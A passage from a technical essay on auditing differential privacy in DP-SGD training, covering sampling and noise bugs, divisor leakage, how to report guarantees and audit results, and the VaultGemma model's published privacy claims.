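- **Too few noise vectors.** The code seeded its random number generator with one of only 100 values. The fitted curve exposed this, but the direct formula did not. A similar mistake once appeared in an official example for JAX, Google's numerical computing library.
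- **Too little noise.** The fitted curve detected the fault when the true epsilon was 1.57. The other methods missed it even at 2.17. This bug can arise when several machines share the work and each adds noise to its own average.

All three bugs change the distribution of a single noisy sum, which is what the audit measures. The audit doesn't test how the code chooses its batches, because the auditor adds the canary after the sampler has drawn the batch. Setting q_c to the real sampling rate doesn't help, because the training code's sampler still never handles the canary. Nasr and colleagues warn that a biased sampler would probably escape their audit, even if they composed the step's bound into a total. In their 2025 survey, Annamalai and colleagues write more generally that audits that modify the training procedure may miss a large class of bugs.

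### Shuffled batches reported as Poisson samples

The best-documented sampling fault is a deliberate shortcut in which developers shuffle the dataset, cut it into equal-sized batches, and report the total epsilon for Poisson sampling. Abadi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they shuffled for efficiency and assumed Poisson sampling to simplify the analysis. Poisson sampling needs random access to the whole dataset, which is slow when the data don't fit in memory. Its batches also vary in size, which forces some systems to recompile the model. Modi and colleagues note that many large-scale implementations still shuffle.

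In the running example, with 60,000 records, both methods give an average batch of 600 and put a record in any given batch with probability 0.01. They differ over an epoch of 100 steps:

- With Poisson sampling, batch sizes vary by about 24 either way. A record misses the whole epoch 37 percent of the time and sometimes enters several batches.
- With shuffling, every batch has exactly 600 records, and each record enters exactly one.

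A step audit gives a per-step epsilon of 0.93 for both, because it measures a batch that already contains the canary.

The extra leakage from fixed-size batches comes from the other records, as Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2025) show with a constructed dataset in *Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD*. To keep the number of records fixed, they compare the target record with an empty one that takes up a place in a batch but has a zero gradient. With a clipping limit of 1, suppose the target's gradient is +1 and every other record's is −1. A batch of b ordinary records then sums to −b. The target takes the place of one of them, so its batch sums to −b + 2, while the batch with the empty record sums to −b + 1. An attacker who adds b to every sum looks for a step that stands out by 2 instead of 1. With Poisson sampling, the target does not displace another record, so its presence changes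 the sum by only 1.

The difference matters most when there is little noise. Take σ = 0.4 and one epoch of 10,000 steps. A shift of 1 is 2.5 standard deviations, which is easy to lose among 10,000 noise values whose largest is typically nearly 4. A shift of 2 is 5 standard deviations and usually stands out. Suppose the attacker guesses "present" if any adjusted sum exceeds 2.2. With shuffling, this happens in about 31 percent of runs with the target and 0.15 percent of runs without it. The ratio is about 200, and ε = 4 allows only 55. Chua and colleagues report these values of δ for the same settings:

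| Batches | δ at ε = 4 |
|---|---|
| Poisson sampling | at most 0.0000118 |
| Shuffled | at least 0.226 |
| Fixed order, no shuffling | about 0.244 |

Shuffling gives almost no more protection than a fixed, known order. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) first described the gap for a single epoch, and *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) showed that it persists over several.

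In the running example the gap is small because σ is 4. The earlier central limit formula uses the variance of a step's likelihood ratio, e^(1/σ²) − 1 = 0.0645. For the dataset above with shuffled batches, the corresponding quantity is

e^(4/σ²) − 2e^(2/σ²) + e^(1/σ²) ≈ 0.0822.

The total μ rises from 0.254 to about 0.287, and the total epsilon from 0.94 to about 1.08, so a reported total of 0.94 would be slightly too low. At σ = 1 the two quantities are 1.7 and 42.5. The approximation is poor there, but the gap clearly widens as the noise shrinks.

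Chua and colleagues prove that, for large enough ε, even a fixed order has a smaller δ than Poisson sampling, because Poisson sampling can put a record in many batches of the same epoch. They conjecture that their dataset is the worst case for shuffling, but nobody has proved it. A developer who shuffles can always use the guarantee for a fixed order, which in the running example is a total epsilon of about 13.

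### What audits of shuffled training found

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, tested whether the gap shows up in real training. They repeatedly trained models with shuffled batches, on data containing either a target record or an empty one, and used likelihood ratios to guess which. Their attackers ranged from one with an ordinary dataset to one who could insert many canary gradients. They calculated each lower bound on epsilon with the direct formula and Clopper–Pearson limits, because nobody knows the trade-off curve for shuffling.

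For a small network trained on clothing images with a claimed total epsilon of 1.0, the audit measured 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. The 3.46 result refutes the claim, but the 0.96 result doesn't confirm it. Smaller batches need less noise for the same claimed epsilon, and the calculations above show the largest gap at low noise. Across the experiments, the leakage reached about four times the claimed epsilon.

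They also audited two shortcuts that are common in code for large datasets. Partial shuffling mixes records only within a limited buffer, and batch-then-shuffle forms the batches first, then shuffles their order. At a claimed epsilon of 0.1, they measured 0.29 for partial shuffling and 1.00 for batch-then-shuffle. They found these variants in 2.6 percent of the public repositories they examined, always in code for non-private training. The risk is that a developer adds clipping and noise to such code without changing the data loader.

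### Alternatives to shuffling

Chua and colleagues offer two replacements. The simpler one is Poisson sampling with a cap on the batch size. The trainer drops random records from batches above the cap and pads smaller ones with dummy records of zero weight, so every batch has the same shape. The cost is an increase in δ of at most

T · (1 + e^ε) · Pr[a batch exceeds the cap],

where T is the number of steps. In the running example, a cap of 800 adds only about 0.0000000001.

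The other replacement is balls-and-bins sampling, also called random allocation. Each record goes into one random batch per epoch, independently of the others, so batch sizes vary. A trainer can implement it by shuffling the data and then cutting it into batches of randomly drawn sizes. Chua and colleagues prove that its privacy guarantee is never worse than that of shuffling, and in practical settings the guarantee was similar to or better than that of Poisson sampling. In tests on two advertising datasets, all three samplers produced models that performed about equally well at practical noise levels.

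In their privacy accounting, Chua and colleagues estimate δ by simulation, so their bound holds only with high probability. They report that Feldman and Shenfeld have since derived bounds that need no simulation.

The 2025 survey by Annamalai and colleagues describes a version of balls-and-bins that assigns the records once and then cycles through the same batches. In the running example, an attacker could add up the 100 sums for each batch. The record would shift one of the 100 totals by 2.5 standard deviations, and the attacker would only have to find out which. The table gives the total epsilon for each scheme, using the same approximations as before. A step audit should measure 0.93 for every scheme.

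| How the code forms batches | Total ε |
|---|---|
| Poisson sampling | 0.94 |
| Balls-and-bins, redrawn every epoch | about 0.94 |
| Shuffled every epoch | at least about 1.08 |
| Balls-and-bins, drawn once and reused | about 8.6 |
| Fixed order that the attacker knows | about 13 |

An auditor can tell most of these schemes apart without running an attack, by logging which records enter each batch and keeping the log private. If every batch has exactly 600 records, the sampling is not Poisson, and the draw is being reused if the batches have the same members in every epoch.

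### Noise that steps or layers share

As shown earlier, a step audit passes code that uses each noise vector twice in a row. Noise can also repeat within a single step, as in the JAX mistake, where the code reused a random seed for different groups of parameters, so two layers of the same shape could receive identical noise. A Dirac canary reads only one entry, where the noise has the right distribution, so the audit again gives 0.93. But an attacker can remove the noise by subtracting one layer's values from the other's. To catch this, the auditor can use a canary with C/√2 in an entry of one layer and −C/√2 in the matching entry of the other. Its length is still C, but if the two layers have the same noise, the noise cancels in its score.

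A per-step estimate can mislead in either direction when a method deliberately correlates noise. In the earlier DP-FTRL example with 128 steps, a record contributes to eight noisy releases. If each release has σ = 4, an audit of one release finds μ = 0.25. The correct total is μ = √8 × 0.25 ≈ 0.71, or an epsilon of about 2.9. The accountant's model for ordinary DP-SGD doesn't fit this method for any q, so an auditor who used it could get an epsilon of about 15 with q = 1 or about 0.07 with q = 1/128.

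### Records that appear too often

The accountant's sampling rate must hold for every record, but training code can sample some records more often. Suppose the trainer corrects an imbalance in the running example by drawing images of a rare class three times as often. Those images enter batches with probability 0.03, which raises the total μ for each of them to about 0.76 and the total epsilon from 0.94 to about 3.2. The average sampling rate across records may still be close to 0.01.

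Duplicates have a similar effect. If the same photograph is in the dataset twice, the total μ for the pair is about 0.51 and the epsilon is about 2.0. The per-record guarantee of epsilon 0.94 is still correct, but it doesn't hold for the person in the photograph, because removing that person means removing both copies.

An auditor can quickly detect the biased sampler from the batch log. Over 10,000 steps, a record sampled at the intended rate should appear about 100 times, give or take 10, while a record from the rare class would appear about 300 times. Finding duplicates requires comparing the records themselves.

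Whole-run audits can find these faults too, if the auditor puts the canaries in the dataset and lets the training code draw them. With 1,000 Dirac canaries that the sampler treats like the rare class, comparing the average scores would typically certify a total epsilon above 2.5, which refutes the claimed 0.94. The same audit would miss shuffling in the running example, because the extra leakage is too small to detect with 1,000 canaries and appears only if the other records' gradients oppose the canary's.

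### Dividing by the size of the dataset

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, argue that the usual analysis omits a division. Proofs treat the noisy sum as the output of a step, but training code then divides that sum, often by Nq, where N is the number of records, or by the actual batch size. If one extra record changes the divisor, it also changes the scale of the noise, and an attacker who sees enough parameters can measure that scale.

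The argument holds for code that computes its divisor from the data. Going from N to N + 1 records changes the variance of the noise by a fraction of about 2/N. An attacker who reads n parameters can estimate the variance to within a fraction of about √(2/n). Each step therefore contributes

μ ≈ √(2n)/N,

assuming that the other records have zero gradients, which the definition of differential privacy allows. One of the models Wang and colleagues study has 1,485,217 parameters. With that model and 60,000 records, the running example has a μ of 0.029 per step from the divisor alone. Over 10,000 steps this grows to about 2.9, and the total epsilon is about 16 instead of 0.94. Random sampling doesn't reduce it, because the divisor changes at every step, whether or not the extra record is in the batch.

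The title, however, overstates the argument. Dividing the noisy sum by a constant is post-processing, so the standard guarantee holds. Wang and colleagues prove this themselves for equal divisors, and Chua and colleagues specify a fixed divisor in a footnote. Nq does reveal the number of records. A developer who treats that number as public can state the guarantee for replacing a record, or for swapping it with an empty one, so that both datasets have the same divisor. This reasoning doesn't cover code that divides by the actual batch size, which depends on which records were sampled at each step.

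Opacus, Meta's open-source library for private training, rounds the divisor Nq down to a whole number. With q = 0.01, going from 60,000 to 60,001 records leaves the divisor at 600, and the usual guarantee holds. Going from 59,999 to 60,000 raises the divisor from 599 to 600, and by the same formula a single step then has a μ of about 2.9 for the large model. Only one dataset size in 100 is affected, but the guarantee is supposed to cover every size.

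Wang and colleagues also audited four published training methods, three of which use Opacus, and in all four measured more leakage than the standard per-step guarantee allows. They ran 10,000 trials of a single step, comparing a dataset of four records with one of five, where the change in divisor is largest. Their audit became too slow for larger datasets, so for those they plotted limits on their own guarantee. That guarantee assumes an attacker who also knows the batch, and they acknowledge that a weaker guarantee shows only a potential violation.

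Standard step audits miss this fault because they score the noisy sum before the division, so both groups of scores have the same scale. The fix is to set the divisor as a constant in the training configuration (600 in the running example) instead of computing it from the data.

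## How to report the measurement and the guarantee

A reader who sees only "ε = 0.94" can't detect most of the faults described in the previous section. They can't tell whether the code shuffled its batches, whether one person supplied two of the records, or whether the figure comes from a proof or an attack. A report should present the guarantee and the measurement separately, with enough detail for someone else to recompute the guarantee and repeat the measurement.

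### What to state about the guarantee

In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Near and Darais (2023) explain that two guarantees with the same epsilon aren't directly comparable if their deltas differ, or if one protects a single photograph and the other protects everything a person contributed. Near, Darais and colleagues published the final version in March 2025, and NIST presents it as help for organisations judging vendors' claims. The guidelines are mainly about guarantees, and no section title in the draft mentions auditing.

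The table lists what a reader needs in order to check a guarantee for DP-SGD, with figures from the running example.

| What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Total ε with its δ | The same run has an ε of about 0.94 at δ = 0.00001 and about 1.2 at δ = 0.0000001 |
| What counts as one record | If a person's photograph is in the data twice, ε for that person is about 2.0 |
| Neighbouring relation | Replacing a record can give about twice the ε of adding or removing one |
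| The sampler that the code ran | The total is 0.94 with Poisson sampling and about 13 with a fixed order that the attacker knows |
| σ, q, number of steps and the divisor | Nobody can recompute the total |
| Accountant | The moments accountant gives 1.26 for the same run |
| Other uses of the private data | Ten such runs on the same records, to choose a learning rate, have a combined ε of up to about 3.4 |

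Upper bounds should be rounded up and lower bounds down. The central limit formula gives 0.94 for the running example and the exact figure is slightly higher, so the guarantee should read 0.95.

### What to state about the measurement

In their 2025 survey, Annamalai and colleagues suggest attaching an "auditing card" to every audit. The card would list the guarantee that the auditor tested, the neighbouring relation, the sampling scheme, the attacker's access and the confidence interval. They found several important papers that never state the neighbouring relation, including one that two of them wrote. Other papers report results as (ε, δ) although their methods test Gaussian DP.

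Besides this card, the report of a single-step audit should state whether the auditor attacked single steps, many canaries in one run, or many complete runs. It should also give the canary's own sampling rate, because a step of the running example has an epsilon of 0.93 at a rate of 1 and about 0.008 at a rate of 0.01.

A report should also give the delta for every measured epsilon. The unsampled step has an epsilon of about 0.36 at δ = 0.01, the value CANIFE uses for a round, and 0.93 at δ = 0.00001. An auditor who compared the two would report a large gap that came entirely from the choice of delta.

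The report should give the raw error counts as well as the confidence limits. Suppose an attack raises one false alarm in 10,000 runs without the canary and detects the canary in 11 of 10,000 runs with it. The direct formula gives log 11, or about 2.4, but the lower bound from Clopper–Pearson limits is zero. Modi and colleagues show that counts of 1 and 11 give zero for any number of trials up to about a million. The report should also give the detection ceiling next to the counts, because without it readers can't tell whether the attack or the number of trials limited the result.

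How an auditor chooses the threshold can matter as much as the attack. Modi and colleagues recomputed their own audits of DP-SGD with two valid methods. When they chose the threshold on separate models, which they then discarded, the lower bounds were still useful but often 3 to 10 times looser. When they corrected for every threshold they had tried, the bound was often close to zero. They also tuned their training and attack settings on models that they discarded.

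If the auditor assumed a Gaussian curve, the report should state and justify that assumption. Modi and colleagues use a two-stage mechanism to show how the assumption can fail for a final model. The first stage draws a random number without using the data. The second adds Gaussian noise to the record's value, but includes the record only if the first number was positive. An attacker who sees only the final output faces an even mixture of "record present" and "record absent", and no single μ describes that mixture. Auditors often justify the Gaussian curve with a central limit theorem, but its proof applies only to an attacker who sees the intermediate outputs.

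The stated confidence applies only to the lower bound. An auditor who guessed at random would almost never refute a guarantee, whether or not the code satisfied it. Annamalai and colleagues are therefore too generous when they write at one point that if an audit fails to refute a guarantee, developers can be assured, at some level of confidence, that their code satisfies it.

### A model report for the running example

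This report describes an imaginary audit with typical results. It treats the step measurement and the total extrapolated from it as separate findings.

> The trainer guarantees a total ε of at most 0.95 at δ = 0.00001, computed with a privacy loss distribution accountant for 10,000 steps of DP-SGD with σ = 4, Poisson sampling at q = 0.01 and a fixed divisor of 600. One record is one photograph, and neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one record. The guarantee holds against an attacker who sees every update but not which records were in each batch. The trainer chose all settings on public data. To measure single steps, the auditor added a Dirac gradient of length C, the canary, to a copy of the noisy sum at every step and kept it out of the model. This gave 10,000 scores with the canary and 10,000 without. A threshold fixed in advance, halfway between the expected centres,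 gave 4,500 false positives and 4,500 false negatives. At 95 percent confidence, and assuming Gaussian scores, a step that contains the record has μ ≥ 0.20, or ε ≥ 0.73 at δ = 0.00001. The claimed noise implies μ = 0.25 and ε = 0.93. The largest ε this audit could have reported is about 50 with the Gaussian assumption and 7.9 without it. From the measured lower bound on μ, an accountant computes a total ε of 0.74 at δ = 0.00001, assuming Poisson sampling at q = 0.01, independent Gaussian noise at every step, and a record whose gradient has length C at every step. The auditor did not measure the total ε on a complete run, but did inspect a private log of the batches. Batch sizes varied by about 24 around 600, and records entered about 100 batches each, as Poisson sampling predicts.

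A reader who doubts one of the premises can change it and recompute the total.

### Two misleading sentences, rewritten

"The empirical ε is five times lower than the theoretical one" suggests that the model leaks a fifth of what the proof allows. Suppose that the auditor planted 1,000 Dirac canaries in the running example and guessed on the 200 most extreme scores. The audit would typically certify 0.20, which is about a fifth of the proven total. A better version would be:

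> The proven total ε is at most 0.95 at δ = 0.00001. An attack with access to every update, which tried to detect 1,000 inserted gradients, gave a lower bound of 0.20 on the total ε at 95 percent confidence. With this many inserted gradients and this method, even the best attack would typically give a lower bound no higher than that.

The last sentence shows that the gap comes from the statistics and is not evidence of extra privacy. If the factor of five came from single steps, the report should give the two per-step figures and leave the total out of the comparison, because the ratio for one step can differ greatly from the ratio for the whole run.

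"The audit found ε of 0.9, matching the guarantee" compares a step with a run. The two figures are close only because q√T happens to be 1 in this example. The sentence also presents an estimate as if it were a bound. A better version would be:

> For a step that is certain to contain the canary, the audit estimated ε at about 0.9 and showed at 95 percent confidence that it is at least 0.73. The claimed noise implies an ε of 0.93. The proven total of 0.95 also depends on the sampling of batches and the independence of the noise, which the audit did not test.

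### Reporting μ or the whole curve

Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, argue that trainers should stop using a single (ε, δ) pair as the main summary of DP-SGD's privacy guarantee. Their example is a CIFAR-10 model with ε = 8 at δ = 0.00001. An attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 10 percent can detect a training record at most 61 percent of the time. A reader who knows only the pair would have to allow for a detection rate as high as 99.95 percent.

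The effect is smaller in the running example but still visible. A guarantee of ε = 0.95 at δ = 0.00001 implies that an attacker with a false positive rate of 10 percent detects the record at most 26 percent of the time. The run's μ of about 0.25 gives a tighter limit of 15 percent.

Reporting an (ε, δ) pair also makes comparisons difficult, because trainers often set δ according to the size of the dataset. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10^−9 has a μ of 1.26, so it is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10^−5, which has a μ of 1.31.

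Gomez and colleagues propose this procedure.

1. Compute the run's full trade-off curve with a numerical accountant.
2. Find the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve lies on or below that curve everywhere. This μ is an upper bound on the leakage, unlike the central limit estimate, which can be too low.
3. Optionally, compute the "regret", which measures how much privacy the Gaussian summary fails to credit. It is the smallest distance by which one must shift the true curve both left and down until it lies on or below the Gaussian one.

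If the regret is below 0.01, they treat μ as a practically complete description. μ then overstates an attacker's best possible advantage (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) by at most two percentage points. They found that DP-SGD passes this test when σ is at least 2 and there are at least 400 steps, so the running example passes easily.

Taking "everywhere" in step 2 literally would give a μ of 25 for the running example, because at extremely small false positive rates the curve of a sampled run approaches the curve of the same run without sampling. At any false positive rate above one in a trillion, the run's curve differs negligibly from the curve for a μ of 0.26, so a trainer can report a μ of 0.26 together with that limit.

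Annamalai and colleagues support the proposal and recommend that auditors compare the measured μ directly with the proven μ instead of converting both to epsilons. In the model report, the measured μ is 0.20 and the proven μ is 0.25. A μ still needs a label that shows whether it covers one step or the whole run, because the two are as easy to confuse as the corresponding epsilons.

Some mechanisms have no useful μ. If only one (ε, δ) pair with a positive δ is known, no finite μ is guaranteed, because the mechanism might expose the record completely with probability δ. In such cases, Gomez and colleagues suggest publishing a table of the curve or the tightest other guarantee available, along with the usual (ε, δ) pair.

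*On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) recommends a μ of about ε/5 for someone used to setting budgets with δ = 0. This rule is for choosing an acceptable μ and doesn't convert a reported (ε, δ) pair to μ. Applied to the running example's ε of 0.95, it would give 0.19, which is lower than the run's actual μ.

### VaultGemma: a published guarantee and a published test

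*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google language model trained with differential privacy from the start and released openly. The model's guarantee is a total epsilon of at most 2.0 at a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10.

They state almost everything in the first table above. A record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a neighbouring dataset replaces one sequence with an empty one. The sampler is Poisson with a cap on the batch size, and the accountant comes from Google's library. Training took 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences.

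They don't state the sampling rate or the number of sequences. The training data has 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences, which suggests a sampling rate of about 0.00004. A rough calculation with that rate gives a total epsilon of about 1.7. This is consistent with the guarantee of 2.0, but a reader can't reproduce that figure exactly.

The guarantee covers a single training sequence rather than a document or a person, because the trainers split long documents across sequences and packed short ones together. Some documents could enter the training mixture up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues say that repeated sequences count as separate records. For a sequence that appears seven times, the standard group privacy bound gives an epsilon of 14 at a δ of about 0.00002. That bound is loose, but the published epsilon of 2.0 doesn't apply to all seven copies together.

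Sinha and colleagues also tested the finished model for memorisation. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from the training data and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or near matches. Earlier Gemma models, trained without differential privacy, reproduced some passages, so the test can detect memorisation.

The test doesn't measure an epsilon. To measure one, the auditor would have to compare passages that were in the training data with similar ones that were not, and count errors in both groups. If the passages were independent samples, finding no matches in a million passages would put the average rate of such copying below about three in a million, at 95 percent confidence, but an average rate is weak evidence about the most exposed sequence.

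A correct step audit of VaultGemma could give a per-step epsilon several times larger than the proven total of 2.0, which a careless reader might mistake for a violation of the guarantee. With VaultGemma's noise multiplier, a step that is certain to contain the sequence has a μ of 1.63, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 11 at the same δ. The total is smaller because each sequence enters only about four of the 100,000 batches.

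The auditor would also have to say where in the code they took the measurement. VaultGemma's trainers build each update from 64 partial gradients and add a share of the noise to each. A canary measured in one partial gradient would have only an eighth of the full noise added to it, which would raise μ to about 13.

VaultGemma is also a case where the full curve would serve readers better than a single μ, because its noise is low enough to give the privacy loss a much heavier tail than a Gaussian has. A Gaussian curve needs a μ of about 0.33 to allow for ε = 2.0 at the stated δ. At a false positive rate of 10 percent, that curve would let an attacker detect a sequence 17 percent of the time. The central limit formula, which is adequate for the middle of the curve, gives about 11 percent.

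### Should a measured epsilon be a metric in its own right?

Some researchers want to use measured figures for more than checking a proof. Andrew and colleagues argue that useful proofs are often missing. For example, no tight analysis covers phones' irregular participation in federated training, or an attacker who sees only the final model. They call their estimate a justifiable metric of privacy for a released model, assuming their attack is strong or even optimal, but stress that it is not a formal bound.

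In simulations of a single Gaussian step with ten million parameters and a known epsilon of 1.0, the method gave an average estimate of 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.07. In real training, the estimate rose sharply when each canary took part two, four or eight times instead of once. A developer could use such results to decide how often a phone should take part, even if the absolute figures are uncertain.

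Modi and colleagues go further and propose designing algorithms to target the audited lower bound as well as the proven epsilon. They expect some researchers to build better attacks and others to build training methods that withstand them. If a method resists every attack for long enough, theorists would have a reason to look for a proof. The first method they offer is a filter that drops outliers during training.

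In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-examined five heuristic defences, which change how a model trains or answers but come with no proof. They adapted the attack to each defence, aimed it at the most vulnerable records, and found about ten times as much leakage as the original evaluations had. DP-SGD tuned for accuracy protected records better than all five defences at similar accuracy, even though its proven epsilon was too large to be a meaningful guarantee.

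"Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading" illustrates the main fault, averaging over records, with a "name and shame" defence that publishes only whether one particular person's record was in the training data. That person has no protection, but in an evaluation over 50,000 records, the attacker's true positive rate would exceed the false positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points. Adding more records would shrink this gap further. The paper also criticises evaluators for using attacks that ignore how a defence works, and for comparing defences with poorly tuned versions of DP-SGD.

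This criticism applies most strongly to averages over ordinary records, such as VaultGemma's memorisation rate. Andrew and colleagues avoid averaging over ordinary users by planting updates at the clipping limit. Modi and colleagues plant outliers. They also address the worry that removing some outliers exposes other records, and report that no ordinary record became as exposed as a canary is under unfiltered DP-SGD.

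Aerni and colleagues recommend using canaries as stand-ins for the most vulnerable records, but this protocol can't determine how well the filter protects the records it keeps, because the filter removes the canaries.

Aerni and colleagues themselves rank the five defences and DP-SGD using only attacks, because the defences have no proof and the proof for their DP-SGD baseline gives almost no guarantee. Both sides therefore accept measured leakage for comparing training methods, provided that the attacks are strong and aimed at the worst cases. The harder question is whether a developer may quote the measured figure as the model's epsilon.

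There is a strong case against comparing products by their audited epsilons. A proven epsilon can only be too high, so a developer who wants a lower one has to improve the proof or the training. An audited epsilon is a lower bound that can be too low, and a developer can lower it further by choosing a weaker attack. A buyer who relied on it would favor the product with the less capable auditor. The comparison is fair only if the same auditor runs the same attacks on both products, with the same number of trials.

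A measured figure also goes out of date. Modi and colleagues call their metric a moving target because new attacks can only raise it. I would therefore report the figure with its date and the attacks used, next to the proven total and never in place of it. The developer should rerun the audit when someone publishes a stronger attack. The proven total stays valid as long as the proof and the code are correct.
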